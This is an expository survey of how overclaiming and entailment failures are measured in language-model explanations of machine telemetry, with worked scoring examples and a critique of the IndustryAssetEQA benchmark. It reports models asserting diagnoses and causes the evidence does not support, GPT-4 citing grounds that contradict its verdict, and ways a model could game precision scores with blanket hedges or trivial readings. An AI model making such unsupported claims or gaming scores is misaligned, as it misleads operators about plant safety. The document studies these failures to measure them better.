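# Measuring overclaims and entailment failures in language-model explanations of physical systems

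## What an explanation of a machine claims, and what the data can support

Pumps, engines, reactors and process plants carry sensors that record temperature, pressure, vibration and other quantities over time. These readings are called telemetry. Monitoring software raises an alarm when a reading strays too far from what is normal for the machine, and an operator then has to work out what has happened and what to do. In a growing number of systems, a language model helps the operator by writing a short explanation of the alarm. These explanations can claim more than the telemetry supports, and researchers have begun to measure how often this happens and by how much.

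Suppose an operator watching a heated vessel sees an alarm with this explanation: the vessel's temperature has moved from its baseline by 4.23 times the sensor's usual noise, at a plausible rate, so the process itself has changed. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026), Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, gave nearly this explanation for a simulated vessel. The size of the movement can be calculated from the recorded data, but the claim that the process changed is an inference. The thermometer might have failed instead, or software might have corrupted a correct reading on its way to the screen. An operator who turns down the heater because of a broken thermometer makes matters worse.

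An overclaim is a claim stated more strongly, more causally or more generally than the evidence supports. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) uses the term "epistemic overreach" for much the same thing in explanations of people's sleep and activity data.

### From templates to language models

The older way to put an alarm into words is a template, a fixed text with slots for the particulars. Klymenko still keeps one as a fallback for when the model fails. It prints the detector's verdict, what the verdict means, two lines of evidence, the times and a suggested check. Template text is dull, but it cannot add anything its developer did not put there, so if it misleads, either the detector or the template's writer is at fault.

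Language models entered this work in about 2024. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024), an early example from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, describes connecting GPT-4 to an existing diagnostic program called PRO-AID. The program holds equations for a healthy plant, based on the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Each equation relates several sensor readings, and if its two sides stop matching, at least one of those sensors or the equipment between them has a fault. Each fault on the program's list causes mismatches in a different set of equations, so the program can identify the fault from the pattern of mismatches. GPT-4 received the list of sensors and faults, the links between them and the current diagnosis, and answered the operator's questions.

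The demonstration used a loop that purifies liquid sodium (the paper's closing remarks call it a molten salt facility). Staff added a false 10 °C to the reading of one thermocouple, TC 117, at the outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later five equations stopped balancing, a pattern that fitted only a fault in that sensor. GPT-4 reported the fault correctly, named the sensors involved and explained why the other candidates did not fit. One injected fault is not enough to estimate an error rate. Later systems have kept the same design, in which a physical or statistical method diagnoses the fault and a language model describes the diagnosis.

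Other developers give the model more of the diagnostic work. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026) lists studies in which language models identify faults from vibration signals, predict remaining useful life, and support root cause analysis and maintenance recommendations. In such systems, much depends on the information the model receives.

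### What the model has to go on

*IndustryAssetEQA* (Shyalika, Patel and Sheth, 2026) turns a public Microsoft dataset into questions and answers about industrial equipment. It divides the record into episodes, each covering one asset over a stated time window, with its readings, events and maintenance history. One episode covers machine_56 for the 24 hours up to 3 a.m. on 2 January 2015, when a component labelled comp3 failed. Software reduces the readings in the window to averages, extremes and slopes. The sample prompt for this episode includes only three numbers: a mean vibration of 39.26, a mean pressure of 124.67, and 477 hours since the last maintenance of comp3.

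The prompt also contains an entry from a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the international standard for the method, describes it as a systematic way of identifying how an item can fail and with what effects. In practice, the analysis produces a table of how parts fail, often with the signs of each failure and what to do about it. The table describes a type of equipment in general, so an entry for blocked valves is not evidence that a valve on this machine has blocked.

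The evidence set is everything an explanation may rely on, and it consists of readings, summaries, logs and engineering knowledge. If the readings had a spike at midnight but the model received only averages, a sentence about the spike would be a guess, even if it were correct.

Evidence sets also contain mistakes. Two of the published samples for machine_56 cover the same 24 hours but give comp3 different fault profiles. In one, comp3 has the profile of a rotor or bearing fault, with vibration as the sensor to watch. In the other, it has the profile of a blocked line or faulty valve, with high pressure and near-normal vibration. A technician would balance a rotor based on the first profile but inspect filters and valves based on the second, so a model could follow either one faithfully and still mislead the technician.

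### Six kinds of claim

To compare an explanation with its evidence set, one must first split the explanation into parts, usually claims. A claim is a statement that a reader can check by itself. In *T-FIX*, a benchmark for explanations in medicine, psychology and cosmology, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) define an "atomic claim" as an indivisible statement that conveys one fact and makes sense without the text around it.

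Claims about machines differ a great deal in what they demand. The examples below are illustrative sentences that a model might write about machine_56.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the evidence set must contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Mean pressure was 124.67. | The recorded values |
| Comparison with normal | Pressure was unusually high. | A baseline for this machine in similar operation |
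| Diagnosis | A discharge valve is stuck. | Known signs of each fault, and tests that exclude the rivals |
| Cause | The valve stuck because dirt got past a worn filter. | Knowledge of the mechanism, or the result of an intervention |
| Counterfactual | Maintenance the day before would have prevented the failure. | A causal model that also accounts for what did happen |
| Recommended action | Open a work order now. | The likely effects of acting and of waiting, and the cost of each |

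Even a sensor reading rests on the assumption that the sensor works. ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2007), a standard for monitoring software, therefore requires acquired data to carry a quality mark such as "good", "bad" or "unknown". A model that doesn't receive this mark can't report that a reading was marked "bad" or "unknown".

Engineers need a baseline to judge whether a reading is normal. ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machine systems* (2025) lists experience, the manufacturer's specifications, commissioning tests, and long-run averages for a given operating state as sources. The three numbers for machine_56 come without a baseline. Yet the reference answer for this episode states that the features deviate from normal thresholds, without giving a threshold. The features it cites are also voltages, although the fault it names is one of vibration.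 Another published episode, for machine_73, has a mean pressure of 99.82 and a mean vibration of 49.66. This is a poor baseline because it comes from one failing machine of a different model, but against it machine_56 looks more like the blocked line than the bad bearing.

Diagnosis, the naming of the fault, is where telemetry usually stops being enough. The 2025 standard from ISO sets out how a diagnostician should proceed:

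1. Make sure that the anomaly does not come from a broken sensor or another part of the monitoring system.
2. Gather the measurements and the fault, operation and maintenance histories, and analyse them.
3. Propose possible causes, always including the possibility that there is no fault.
4. Test the candidates with targeted measurements, inspections or simulations.
5. Form the diagnosis from the candidates that survive, and only then recommend an action.

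The fourth step is difficult for a model that sees only a finished episode, because the model can propose candidates but someone else has to take the measurements. The standard also distinguishes a hypothesis that the tests have failed to reject from one that they support strongly enough to accept. A sentence such as "the valve is stuck" hides this distinction. Listing more symptoms does little to help if they all derive from the same physical quantity, because according to the standard they carry no further information.

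Sensor data can establish a diagnosis when combined with enough other knowledge. At Argonne, that knowledge was the conservation equations and a closed list of faults. Klymenko's single-channel detectors correctly attributed 234 of 260 simulated incidents, using a calibrated noise level and a limit on how fast the quantity can plausibly change. Neither appears in the few readings around an alarm.

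### Why causes and counterfactuals need more than data

A causal claim is even harder to establish from observation. For example, a pump's bearing temperature and vibration may rise together because the vibration is heating the bearing, or because a loss of oil is causing both. The telemetry can look identical in the two cases, but balancing the rotor would cool the bearing only in the first.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove a theorem about this difficulty in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They describe a system as a set of mechanisms, each of which determines one variable from its causes and from outside influences. They distinguish three layers of questions about the system: what one sees, what happens if one acts, and what would have happened had one acted differently. They prove that, for almost any such system, information from one layer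 leaves some questions at a higher layer unanswered. For example, another set of mechanisms fits every observation but disagrees about the effect of an action, so more telemetry of the same kind does not help. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) deals with a version closer to a single machine's logbook, in which two models agree on one finite history but disagree about an intervention.

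The theorem assumes no knowledge of a system's mechanisms, but people know more about the mechanisms of machines than about those of most systems, because they designed the machines. Bareinboim and colleagues note that where a science has worked out the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics, one can compute the effect of an action. They also show that partial knowledge, such as a diagram of what influences what, can be enough to answer some questions. So the engineering knowledge in the evidence set may justify a causal claim about a pump, although a worn or damaged pump may no longer behave as its designers intended.

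*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes counterfactual questions, which ask about a different past for events that have already occurred, from questions about interventions, which typically concern future outcomes. Shyalika and colleagues pose a counterfactual question about machine_56: how would the risk of failure have changed if somebody had serviced comp3 just before the window? Their reference answer is that it would have fallen from about 1.000 to about 0.000. They fit a statistical risk model to past episodes, change the 477 hours since maintenance to zero, and read off the new risk. They leave all the other readings unchanged, although real maintenance would presumably have altered some of them. They describe the outputs as surrogate risk estimates, "not proven causal effects", but an operator who reads only that the risk would have dropped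 to zero doesn't see that caveat.

A recommended action depends on how much the possible outcomes matter, which no sensor records. The sample recommendation for machine_56 is to open a work order because the estimated risk exceeds 0.50. Somebody chose that threshold, and a higher one might be sensible for a plant with a spare pump, or a much lower one for a reactor. An action can also sometimes be justified before the cause is known. Shutting a machine down at dangerous pressure is right whatever produced the pressure, but the explanation should then give the pressure as the reason, not a cause that nobody has established.

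### Entailment

Evidence entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the evidence is true. Many practical checks use a looser standard and require only that the claim be very probably true given the evidence. In natural language inference (NLI), a person or a trained model takes one text as evidence and another as a claim, and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction, or neither.

Suppose the evidence is that the mean pressure over the window was 124.67. This evidence entails that the pressure reached at least 124 at some point, and it contradicts the claim that the pressure never rose above 110. The claim that a valve has stuck gets the label "neither". The claim that the pressure was high also gets "neither", unless the evidence includes a baseline.

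Contradiction and "neither" both count as entailment failures, but they call for different responses. An operator can catch a contradicted claim by checking it against the record. A claim labeled "neither" may well be true, but the operator can't use the record to find out. Claims about diagnoses, causes and counterfactuals mostly fail because the record doesn't settle them.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

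A claim can be entailed by the evidence and still be false if the evidence is wrong. In 26 of Klymenko's 260 incidents, the detectors identified the wrong cause. The system's rules required explanations to repeat the detectors' decision, so every explanation of those incidents that passed its checks gave the wrong cause.

A verdict can also be true of the plant when the explanation for it is not faithful to the evidence, meaning that it claims something the evidence does not support. In the Argonne demonstration, the operator asked GPT-4 about TC 119, a thermocouple in good order. GPT-4 listed a rising mean, a rising standard deviation, less consistent readings, and a change in a spectral measure after the eleventh data point. It then concluded from these metrics that the sensor was operating normally. Dave and colleagues count the answer as correct. The verdict is correct, and PRO-AID's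 diagnosis, which identified a fault only in TC 117, would have supported it. But the trends GPT-4 gave as its grounds do not support the verdict, and it had just cited rather similar trends as signs of a fault in TC 117.

Havaldar and colleagues define a plausible explanation as one that seems intuitively reasonable to an average observer. A textbook account of bearing wear is plausible for almost any noisy pump, whether or not the bearing has worn. An operator who has only the text of the explanation can judge little beyond its plausibility.

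The word "faithful" has a second use that causes confusion here. Havaldar and colleagues, like many researchers on explainable AI, call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argued that a model's account of its own output is not faithful in this sense, because the model generates the account in the same way as the answer, without consulting a record of the computation behind it. That argument concerns a model's explanations of its own output and does not directly address its explanations of a physical system such as a pump. A model might misreport how it arrived at "the valve is stuck" and still cite evidence that proves the valve is stuck, or it might accurately report bad reasoning.

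In systems like Argonne's, a program other than the language model makes the diagnosis. Argonne's uses PRO-AID, so an operator would want to see PRO-AID's reasoning. Anyone can inspect that reasoning as a list of the equations that stopped balancing and the faults that could have caused the imbalance.

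## How overclaims and entailment are defined and scored

Suppose a language model explains the failure of machine_56 like this:

> Mean vibration was 39.26 and pressure was high. Component 3 had gone 477 hours without service, and the bearing is wearing. Servicing would have prevented the failure.

The explanation is invented, but its numbers come from the record that Shyalika and colleagues published. To measure how far such a text goes beyond its evidence, a scorer decides what counts as evidence, splits the text into claims, labels each claim, and combines the labels into a score. Every step involves choices, and some change the score a good deal.

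### Scoring one explanation

The evidence set for this example consists of the 24-hour window, a mean vibration of 39.26, a mean pressure of 124.67, the 477 hours since component 3 was last serviced, and the failure of component 3. It does not include a healthy baseline.

The example omits the FMEA entry that accompanies these numbers in the sample prompt, titled "High discharge pressure / process restriction". A checker that compares one text with another could accept "pressure was high" because of this title alone, so a scorer who includes general engineering knowledge has to keep it separate from the facts about the machine.

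*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which a language model splits the text into small claims and a second step checks each one. The invented explanation makes five claims, about the vibration value, the high pressure, the 477 hours, the wearing bearing and the preventable failure. Another splitter might divide the claim about the 477 hours into two, that somebody has serviced component 3 before and that this was 477 hours ago. The text would then have six claims, three of them supported, and would get a better score for the same content. Splitters can also add claims that are not in the text, so *CORE* requires the original sentences to entail at least a set share of the claims.

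The scorer then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or open (the "neither" of NLI). The record supports the vibration value and the 477 hours. The other three claims are open because the record has no baseline, no tests that exclude other faults and no causal model.

Claim precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims, which here is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.40. The unsupported claim rate is the remainder, 0.60. Researchers also use several other measures:

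| Measure | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Claim precision | supported claims ÷ all claims |
| Unsupported claim rate | (contradicted + open claims) ÷ all claims |
| Entailment pass rate at threshold *t* | texts with an entailment probability of at least *t* ÷ all texts |
| Share of rubric items flagged | items answered "yes, this fault is present" ÷ all items |
| Mean severity, from 0 to 1 | (mean rating − 1) ÷ (number of levels − 1) |
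| Severe overclaim rate | texts rated in the worst category ÷ all rated texts |

The entailment pass rate needs a threshold because an NLI model gives a probability for each label. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model gives entailment probabilities of 0.97 for the vibration value, 0.95 for the 477 hours, 0.62 for the high pressure, 0.35 for the bearing and 0.20 for the prevented failure. Two of the five claims pass at a threshold of 0.80, and three pass at 0.60. Each probability is the model's confidence that the evidence entails the claim, not an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true, such as how likely the bearing is to be worn.

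The pass rate also depends on the unit of text scored, so a published rate means little unless the unit and threshold are reported with it. Shyalika and colleagues apply a threshold of 0.80 to single sentences. Each of the three sentences in the invented explanation has at least one open claim, so even a perfect checker would pass none of them, and the pass rate would be 0. If the model had given each claim its own sentence, the pass rate would be 0.40. Scoring whole explanations also requires a rule for combining sentence results, and the strictest rule passes an explanation only if every sentence passes.

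A rubric applies a fixed list of questions to the whole text instead of scoring each claim. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* uses 16 yes-or-no items, and the score is the share that a judge flags. An explanation with one unsupported cause gets the same mark on the item about unsupported causes as one with ten.

With an ordinal scale, a rater places the text in one of several ordered categories, such as none, mild, moderate and severe, numbered 1 to 4. Averaging the ratings assumes that the step from none to mild is as large as the step from moderate to severe. Four explanations rated 1, 1, 2 and 4 have a mean severity of 2, and so do four explanations all rated 2. The severe overclaim rate is 25% for the first group and zero for the second.

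A system's score over many explanations can be the mean of their precisions, where precision is the share of claims that are supported, or a single precision for all the claims pooled together. If a system writes one explanation with 2 of 5 claims supported and another with all 20 supported, the first method gives 0.70 and the second gives 22/25, or 0.88. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), a framework for scoring errors in the output of scientific agents, uses both methods.

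Some texts make no claims at all ("Please inspect the machine"), so their precision is zero divided by zero. *MedBench v5* (2026), a benchmark for clinical models, leaves these texts out of the average, because counting them as free of unsupported claims would make a model look safer than it is. Leaving them out still benefits a model that makes no claims on the hard cases, so the number of excluded texts should appear next to the score.

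### Adding a baseline, adding hedges

Suppose the evidence set also includes a baseline showing that, in healthy operation, the machine's daily mean pressure stays between 95 and 105 and its daily mean vibration between 36 and 44. The claim that pressure was high is now supported, so precision rises from 0.40 to 0.60 even though the text is unchanged.

The baseline also shows that the vibration was ordinary. This counts against a worn bearing but doesn't rule one out, since early wear may not show in a daily average. Claim precision stays the same because the claim about the bearing is still unsupported.

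The scorer should use the baseline only if the model had it too. Otherwise a lucky guess about the pressure would count as a supported claim. For the same reason, if one system receives baselines and another doesn't, any difference in their scores partly reflects the difference in their evidence.

Hedged wording is harder to score. Suppose the baseline is removed again and the model writes that pressure "may have been" high, that the bearing "may be" wearing and that servicing "might have" prevented the failure. Read literally, these are only claims of possibility, and the record excludes none of them, so a literal scorer would accept all five claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, follow the opposite rule in their study of causal language in research papers. They classify a hedged claim as if the hedge were absent and only lower their confidence in the classification.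 If the same rule is applied to support, hedging does not make an unsupported claim count as supported.

| Claim | Record alone | Baseline added | Hedged, taken literally | Hedged, hedge ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean vibration was 39.26 | supported | supported | supported | supported |
| Pressure was high | open | supported | supported | open |
| 477 hours without service | supported | supported | supported | supported |
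| The bearing is wearing | open | open | supported | open |
| Servicing would have prevented the failure | open | open | supported | open |
| **Claim precision** | **0.40** | **0.60** | **1.00** | **0.40** |

Neither rule is satisfactory. Under the literal rule, a developer can get a perfect score by training a model to put "may" in front of every claim. The rule that ignores hedges gives no credit for accurately expressing uncertainty, so training a model to maximise that score would not teach it to express doubt.

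*CORE* suggests a partial solution. Jiang and colleagues designed it to stop models from inflating their precision with trivial statements, such as repeating ten times that Joe Biden is a human. It lists statements that hold for almost any subject in the domain, and weights each claim by how surprising it is given those statements (the negative logarithm of its probability). It drops claims that those statements already entail, and never counts both of two claims if one entails the other. "The bearing may be wearing" is true of nearly every machine that has a bearing, so it would be dropped given a list of obvious statements about machines. The hedged explanation would then have a precision of 1.00 over only two claims, both of them readings, and the small number of claims would show how little it contains.

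An explanation can also state uncertainty as a claim about the evidence, such as "The record has no vibration baseline, so it does not show whether the bearing is worn." The record supports this claim, and a technician can use it to decide what to look for.

### Why the measures disagree

Claim precision can be high even when many explanations contain an unsupported claim. Suppose each explanation has six claims, and each claim has an independent probability of 0.95 of being supported. The probability that all six are supported is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, so about one explanation in four would contain an unsupported claim. With 14 claims, fewer than half of the explanations would be fully supported. For 95% of the six-claim explanations to be fully supported, each claim would need a probability of about 0.991.

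The assumption that errors are independent is often wrong. If a model wrongly decides that a bearing is worn, it will probably also get the remedy wrong. *MedBench v5* separately measures the extent to which unsupported claims become premises for later reasoning. At the same claim precision, the share of the six-claim explanations that are fully supported can range from 70%, if no explanation contains more than one error, to 95%, if errors are concentrated in as few explanations as possible. An evaluator who cares about whole explanations therefore has to count the fully supported ones directly.

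A claim that turns out to be true can still fail entailment. Suppose a model diagnoses a worn bearing in machine_56 from a record that doesn't show any wear, and a technician later opens the machine and confirms the diagnosis. Changing the label to "supported" after the inspection would reward guessing. The inspection result belongs in a separate score for the accuracy of the system's diagnoses.

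Equal weighting is another source of disagreement. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested what happens when the one claim that matters most is wrong. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 queries at paragraph length, then had it rewrite each answer twice, once with the key information falsified and once with it left out. They also had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important to the query. For queries with a single right answer, the results were:

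| Measure | Original answer | Key claim falsified | Key claim left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision over all claims | 82.6% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
| Precision over vital claims | 72.8% | 48.7% | 72.2% |
| Answers with any unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 89.5% | 42.2% |

Ordinary precision fell by only six points when the answer to the question was altered to be wrong. Flagging any response with an unsupported vital claim separated altered from unaltered answers much better, although it also flagged 45% of the unaltered ones. It separated them less well (52.7% against 73.8%) for open-ended queries, such as a request for a biography, partly because it is less clear which claims are vital.

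If somebody asks why component 3 failed, only the claim about the bearing answers the question. Precision over vital claims is then 0 for the invented explanation, rather than 0.40. But if the question is "What is happening with machine_56?", nearly every claim could be vital. Wanner and colleagues leave open where finer weights should come from.

As their last column suggests, no form of precision penalizes a model for leaving out the key claim. A model could write that mean vibration was 39.26, that mean pressure was 124.67 and that 477 hours had passed since the last service, and get a claim precision of 1.00, a pass rate of 1.00 and no overclaims without explaining anything. The filter in *CORE* doesn't help, because an exact reading is hard to predict and so counts as informative.

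The usual remedy is a second score for what the text should have covered. Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026), in *SFBench*, had experts grade explanations of whether claims in materials science are feasible. The experts rated each explanation on two five-level scales, one for correctness (from "unsound" to "sound") and one for completeness. Costello and colleagues rescale each to run from 0 to 1, as in the formula for mean severity above, except that here a high number is good. They then take the harmonic mean:

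combined score = 2 × correctness × completeness ÷ (correctness + completeness)

The harmonic mean of correctness and completeness is low whenever either score is low. If an expert gave the list of readings full marks for correctness and the bottom mark for completeness, its combined score would be 0.

How much an explanation must cover depends on its conclusion. In *SFBench*, one good reason is enough to explain why something is infeasible, but an explanation of why something is feasible has to cover every aspect the expert considers crucial. Similarly, in a plant, one reading above a safety limit is enough to justify stopping a machine, but saying it is safe to restart requires checking everything that could still be wrong.

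Somebody has to decide what a complete diagnosis contains. Li and Groth (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems*, argue that naming the right fault is not enough, because two models can reach the same diagnosis by different routes, one through the physical mechanism and one through a coincidence in the data. They propose to judge diagnostic systems by these criteria as well:

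- Causal consistency: the reasoning fits plausible fault mechanisms and the ways in which faults spread through the plant.
- Explanation fidelity: the explanation reflects how the model actually reached its answer.
- Physical plausibility: the account makes physical sense.

Li and Groth also want a diagnosis to separate root causes from symptoms and show the operator which plant functions are affected and which consequences matter for a safe response. A scorer could use these as the required points for completeness. The list of readings would cover none of them.

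These criteria don't replace entailment, and Li and Groth warn against mistaking a plausible explanation for a valid one. Their perspective paper has no formulas or experiments, and they acknowledge that causal consistency is difficult to assess for unseen faults. To use the criteria, an evaluator would have to turn them into questions for experts or checks against a model of the plant.

### Overclaiming as a gap between levels

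An unsupported claim rate gives the number of claims that go beyond the evidence, but not how far they go. One way to measure the distance is to place both the claim and the evidence on Bareinboim and colleagues' three layers (seeing, acting, and what would have happened otherwise). Joshi and colleagues do this for research on the inner workings of language models. They call the layers rungs, number them from 1 to 3, and define a gap score for each claim:

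gap = max(0, rung of the claim − rung of the method behind it)

A correlation is rung 1 evidence, and an experiment that changes something and measures the effect is rung 2 evidence. Rung 3 requires evidence about what would have happened in the particular case, or proof that a mechanism is necessary or unique. A claim's rung depends on its wording. "Correlates with" makes a rung 1 claim, and "causally affects" makes a rung 2 claim. Joshi and colleagues place "the circuit" at rung 3 because "the" can imply that there is no other circuit. A model can overclaim in the same way when it explains a machine, for instance by writing "the cause" when the evidence supports only "a possible cause".

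Joshi and colleagues scored 185 claims from 50 papers, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the main annotator under human oversight. They found a gap above zero in 53.5% of the claims and a gap of two rungs in 12.4%. The share with a gap above zero depends somewhat on the procedure. It fell to 47.0% when they excused phrases that may just be conventional in the field, and to 41.9% when the same model scored the claims from a single fixed prompt. The treatment of verbs is not entirely consistent. Their codebook places "encodes" at rung 3, but their checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association, which is rung 1. Anyone who adapts the method to machines would need a tested list for phrases like "due to", "leads to" and "drives".

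For machine_56, the telemetry is evidence at rung 1 because nobody changed anything to see what would happen. "Servicing would have prevented the failure" is a rung 3 claim, so its gap is 2. The other claims describe the machine's state and have a gap of 0, even though the record doesn't support two of them. Of those two, "pressure was high" needs a baseline and "the bearing is wearing" needs a test that rules out other faults, but neither needs evidence from a higher rung. If the text had said that wear caused the failure, that claim would also have a gap. The gap score therefore covers only the causal part of overclaiming, and has to be reported with a separate label for whether the record supports the claim.

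The gap can also reveal an overclaim that would probably pass an entailment check. If the evidence set includes the output of Shyalika and colleagues' risk model, in which a fresh service removes nearly all the risk, the claim "servicing would have prevented the failure" looks well supported, but the model is a logistic regression that does not account for hidden common causes. Under the codebook, its output counts as a correlation, so the evidence is still at rung 1 and the gap is still 2.

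Joshi and colleagues recommend closing a gap by strengthening the method or weakening the claim. To strengthen the method, an operator could service some randomly chosen machines early and compare their failure rates with the rest. This would provide rung 2 evidence, enough to say that early service reduces failures in machines of this kind, but not that it would have prevented this machine's failure. It is easier to weaken the claim and write that, in a model fitted to past episodes, the predicted risk is lower when the service is recent. That sentence has a gap of 0 when the evidence set includes the model's output.

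### Whether severity should depend on consequences

Raters who call an overclaim severe may mean that it goes far beyond the evidence or that it could do a lot of damage, and published scales differ on which meaning they use. In *Tone Matters* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, GPT-4o-mini rates unsupported content from 1 to 5 by how confident and specific it is. On such a scale, "the inner ring of the bearing has a two-millimetre crack" is more severe than "the bearing is wearing".

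*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, bases severity on consequences. Experts rate possible actions for a patient from 1 (very inappropriate) to 9 (very appropriate). Recommending an inappropriate action and failing to recommend an appropriate one both count as harms. Mild, moderate and severe harms get weights of 1, 8 and 24.

There is a good case for including consequences in the score. Suppose a model claims without evidence that a strainer is dirty in one explanation, and that a relief valve, which opens to let out dangerous pressure, is working in another. A scale based only on missing support would rate the two claims the same. But the strainer claim may waste an hour of someone's time, while the valve claim could lead an operator to keep running a vessel that has lost its last protection.

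Consequences are hard to build into a single severity rating. The same sentence with the same evidence can be severe at one site and mild at another, and a benchmark with no information about the site can't determine which rating applies. Consequences also can't turn a supported claim into an overclaim. "Pressure passed the shutdown limit" may be very important to an operator, but if the record shows that it happened, the claim's severity as an overclaim is zero.

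The choice of weights also affects which explanation scores worse. Suppose one explanation has three mild overclaims and another has a single severe one. With weights of 1, 8 and 24, they score 3 and 24, so the second is far worse. With weights of 1, 2 and 3 they tie, and a plain count makes the first worse. The weights in *First, do NOHARM* came from a search for values that kept the ranking of models stable, which is reasonable for a leaderboard but doesn't establish that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

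*Tracing the Cascade* weights errors using a network of scientific concepts. An error about a highly connected concept counts for more because other conclusions depend on it. A plant's diagram of pipes and equipment could be used in the same way, but it would give too little weight to the relief valve, which is critical despite having few connections.

Severity needs its own measure because error rates predict it poorly. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) rated the severity of errors from 21 open-weight models on a nine-level scale and found that models with the same accuracy could differ about tenfold in how often they made catastrophic errors. Larger models were sometimes more accurate overall, but a larger share of their remaining errors were severe.

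Based on these cases, I think it is better to rate missing support on its own and to use the consequences to set how much support a claim needs.

 Decision analysis gives a simple way to do this:

expected loss = probability that the claim is wrong × cost of acting on it if it is wrong

Suppose the claim about the strainer has a 50% chance of being wrong and a needless inspection costs $200, so the expected loss is $100. If the claim about the relief valve has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the resulting accident would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000. A check that accepts any claim with a probability of at least 0.95 would reject the strainer claim and accept the far more dangerous valve claim. A plant that knows its own costs can set a stricter threshold for relief valves than for strainers, while the ratings of missing support stay comparable across sites.

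## A benchmark with an expert panel: the IndustryAssetEQA study

The record of machine_56 comes from a study that measured overclaiming with both an entailment check and an expert panel. In April 2026, Shyalika and colleagues at the University of South Carolina and IBM tested whether a language model makes fewer unsupported claims about equipment when other software supplies its evidence and checks its output. Experts rated severe overclaiming at 28% with a plain language model and 2% with the full system. The share of sentences that passed the entailment check rose from 0.08 to 0.72 with GPT-4o-mini and from 0.10 to 0.78 with Claude Sonnet 4.

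The full system probably does better, but the size of the improvement is much less certain because the expert study used only 22 question-answer pairs and several of the published numbers are inconsistent with each other.

### How the system produces an answer

The first component, the fact extractor, turns raw telemetry into episodes. For each failure in the Microsoft data, it summarises each sensor's readings from the 24 hours up to the failure by their average, spread, extremes and slope. It also records the number of logged errors, the number of distinct error types, the hours since each component's last maintenance, and the machine's age and model. For comparison, it samples up to 50 healthy windows per machine, each with no failure in the following 24 hours. A failure window ends at the moment of failure, so the system explains these breakdowns after they have happened.

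The episodic store, a small database, keeps each episode under a fixed identifier. Other parts of the system can search the store by machine, label or value, for example to find every episode in which vibration went above 60.

Engineering knowledge comes from a knowledge graph, a network of facts built from FMEA tables. It covers 63 failure modes in nine equipment categories and has 210 entries joined by 1,004 relationships, such as "indicated by" and "mitigated by". Shyalika and colleagues tested these relationships for entailment against specifications written in the style of ISO standards, and judged 96.0% of them valid. They also report support by relationship type, and the best-supported type reached only about 76.7%. An overall rate can't exceed the highest rate among its parts, so the two figures must measure different things, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

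For counterfactual questions, the system uses a risk simulator, the logistic regression behind the risk estimates for machine_56. It takes an episode's features, *x*, and gives a probability for each possible label, including "healthy". To simulate an intervention, the program replaces one or more features with new values, giving *x′*, and runs the regression again:

risk before = 1 − P(healthy | *x*)

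risk after = 1 − P(healthy | *x′*)

change in risk = risk after − risk before

The simulator also gives a confidence score, 0.5 + 0.5 × min(1, |risk before − 0.5| ÷ 0.5), which equals the larger of the risk and one minus the risk. The paper calls the confidence level in a sample output "calibrated", but the formula doesn't compare the regression's predictions with real outcomes. A badly overconfident regression will therefore also produce high confidence scores.

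The prompt builder then assembles the request to the language model. The request lists the evidence, instructs the model to use only that evidence, and requires a reply in JSON, a structured text format that software can read. The reply must have four fields: a direct answer, the reasoning, the sources and a confidence level. Answers about counterfactuals and actions must also give the risk before and after, and a direction of change that matches the two numbers.

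Finally, a verifier checks the reply against the episodic store to confirm that the cited episode exists, that it contains the cited features, and that any file and row numbers match. A safety gate flags replies that fail and sends problematic cases to a person. These checks can catch an invented source, but they don't establish that a real source supports the claim. For example, they would pass an answer that cites a machine's actual voltage as proof of a worn bearing.

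### The questions and their reference answers

Shyalika and colleagues built 13,241 episodes from four public datasets and wrote questions of five types about them, using a program with fixed rules.

| Dataset | Source of the data | Episodes | Descriptive | Temporal | Diagnostic | Counterfactual | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft PdM | 100 simulated machines | 5,716 | 5,716 | 5,716 | 5,716 | 761 | 902 |
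| C-MAPSS | NASA's simulated turbofan engines | 4,842 | 4,842 | 4,842 | 4,842 | none | none |
| Genesis | A demonstration rig that sorts wood and metal | 478 | 120 | 478 | 214 | 210 | 23 |
| Hydraulic systems | A laboratory test rig | 2,205 | 2,205 | 2,205 | 50 | 2,184 | 2,205 |

None of the data come from a working plant. About 60% of the 43,231 questions are descriptive or temporal, such as "What was the average vibration?" or "How many distinct error types occurred?", and a model can answer these by copying a number from the record. About 15% are counterfactual or action questions, which are the most likely to produce a dangerous overclaim.

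The diagnostic questions are easier than their name suggests, because the sample question already contains the diagnosis. It asks why the episode for machine_56 has the label comp3, and the prompt tells the model to explain "why the episode has the given label". The model does not have to identify the fault or decide whether the evidence is good enough to identify it. Asking the model to justify a fixed conclusion may well encourage overclaiming.

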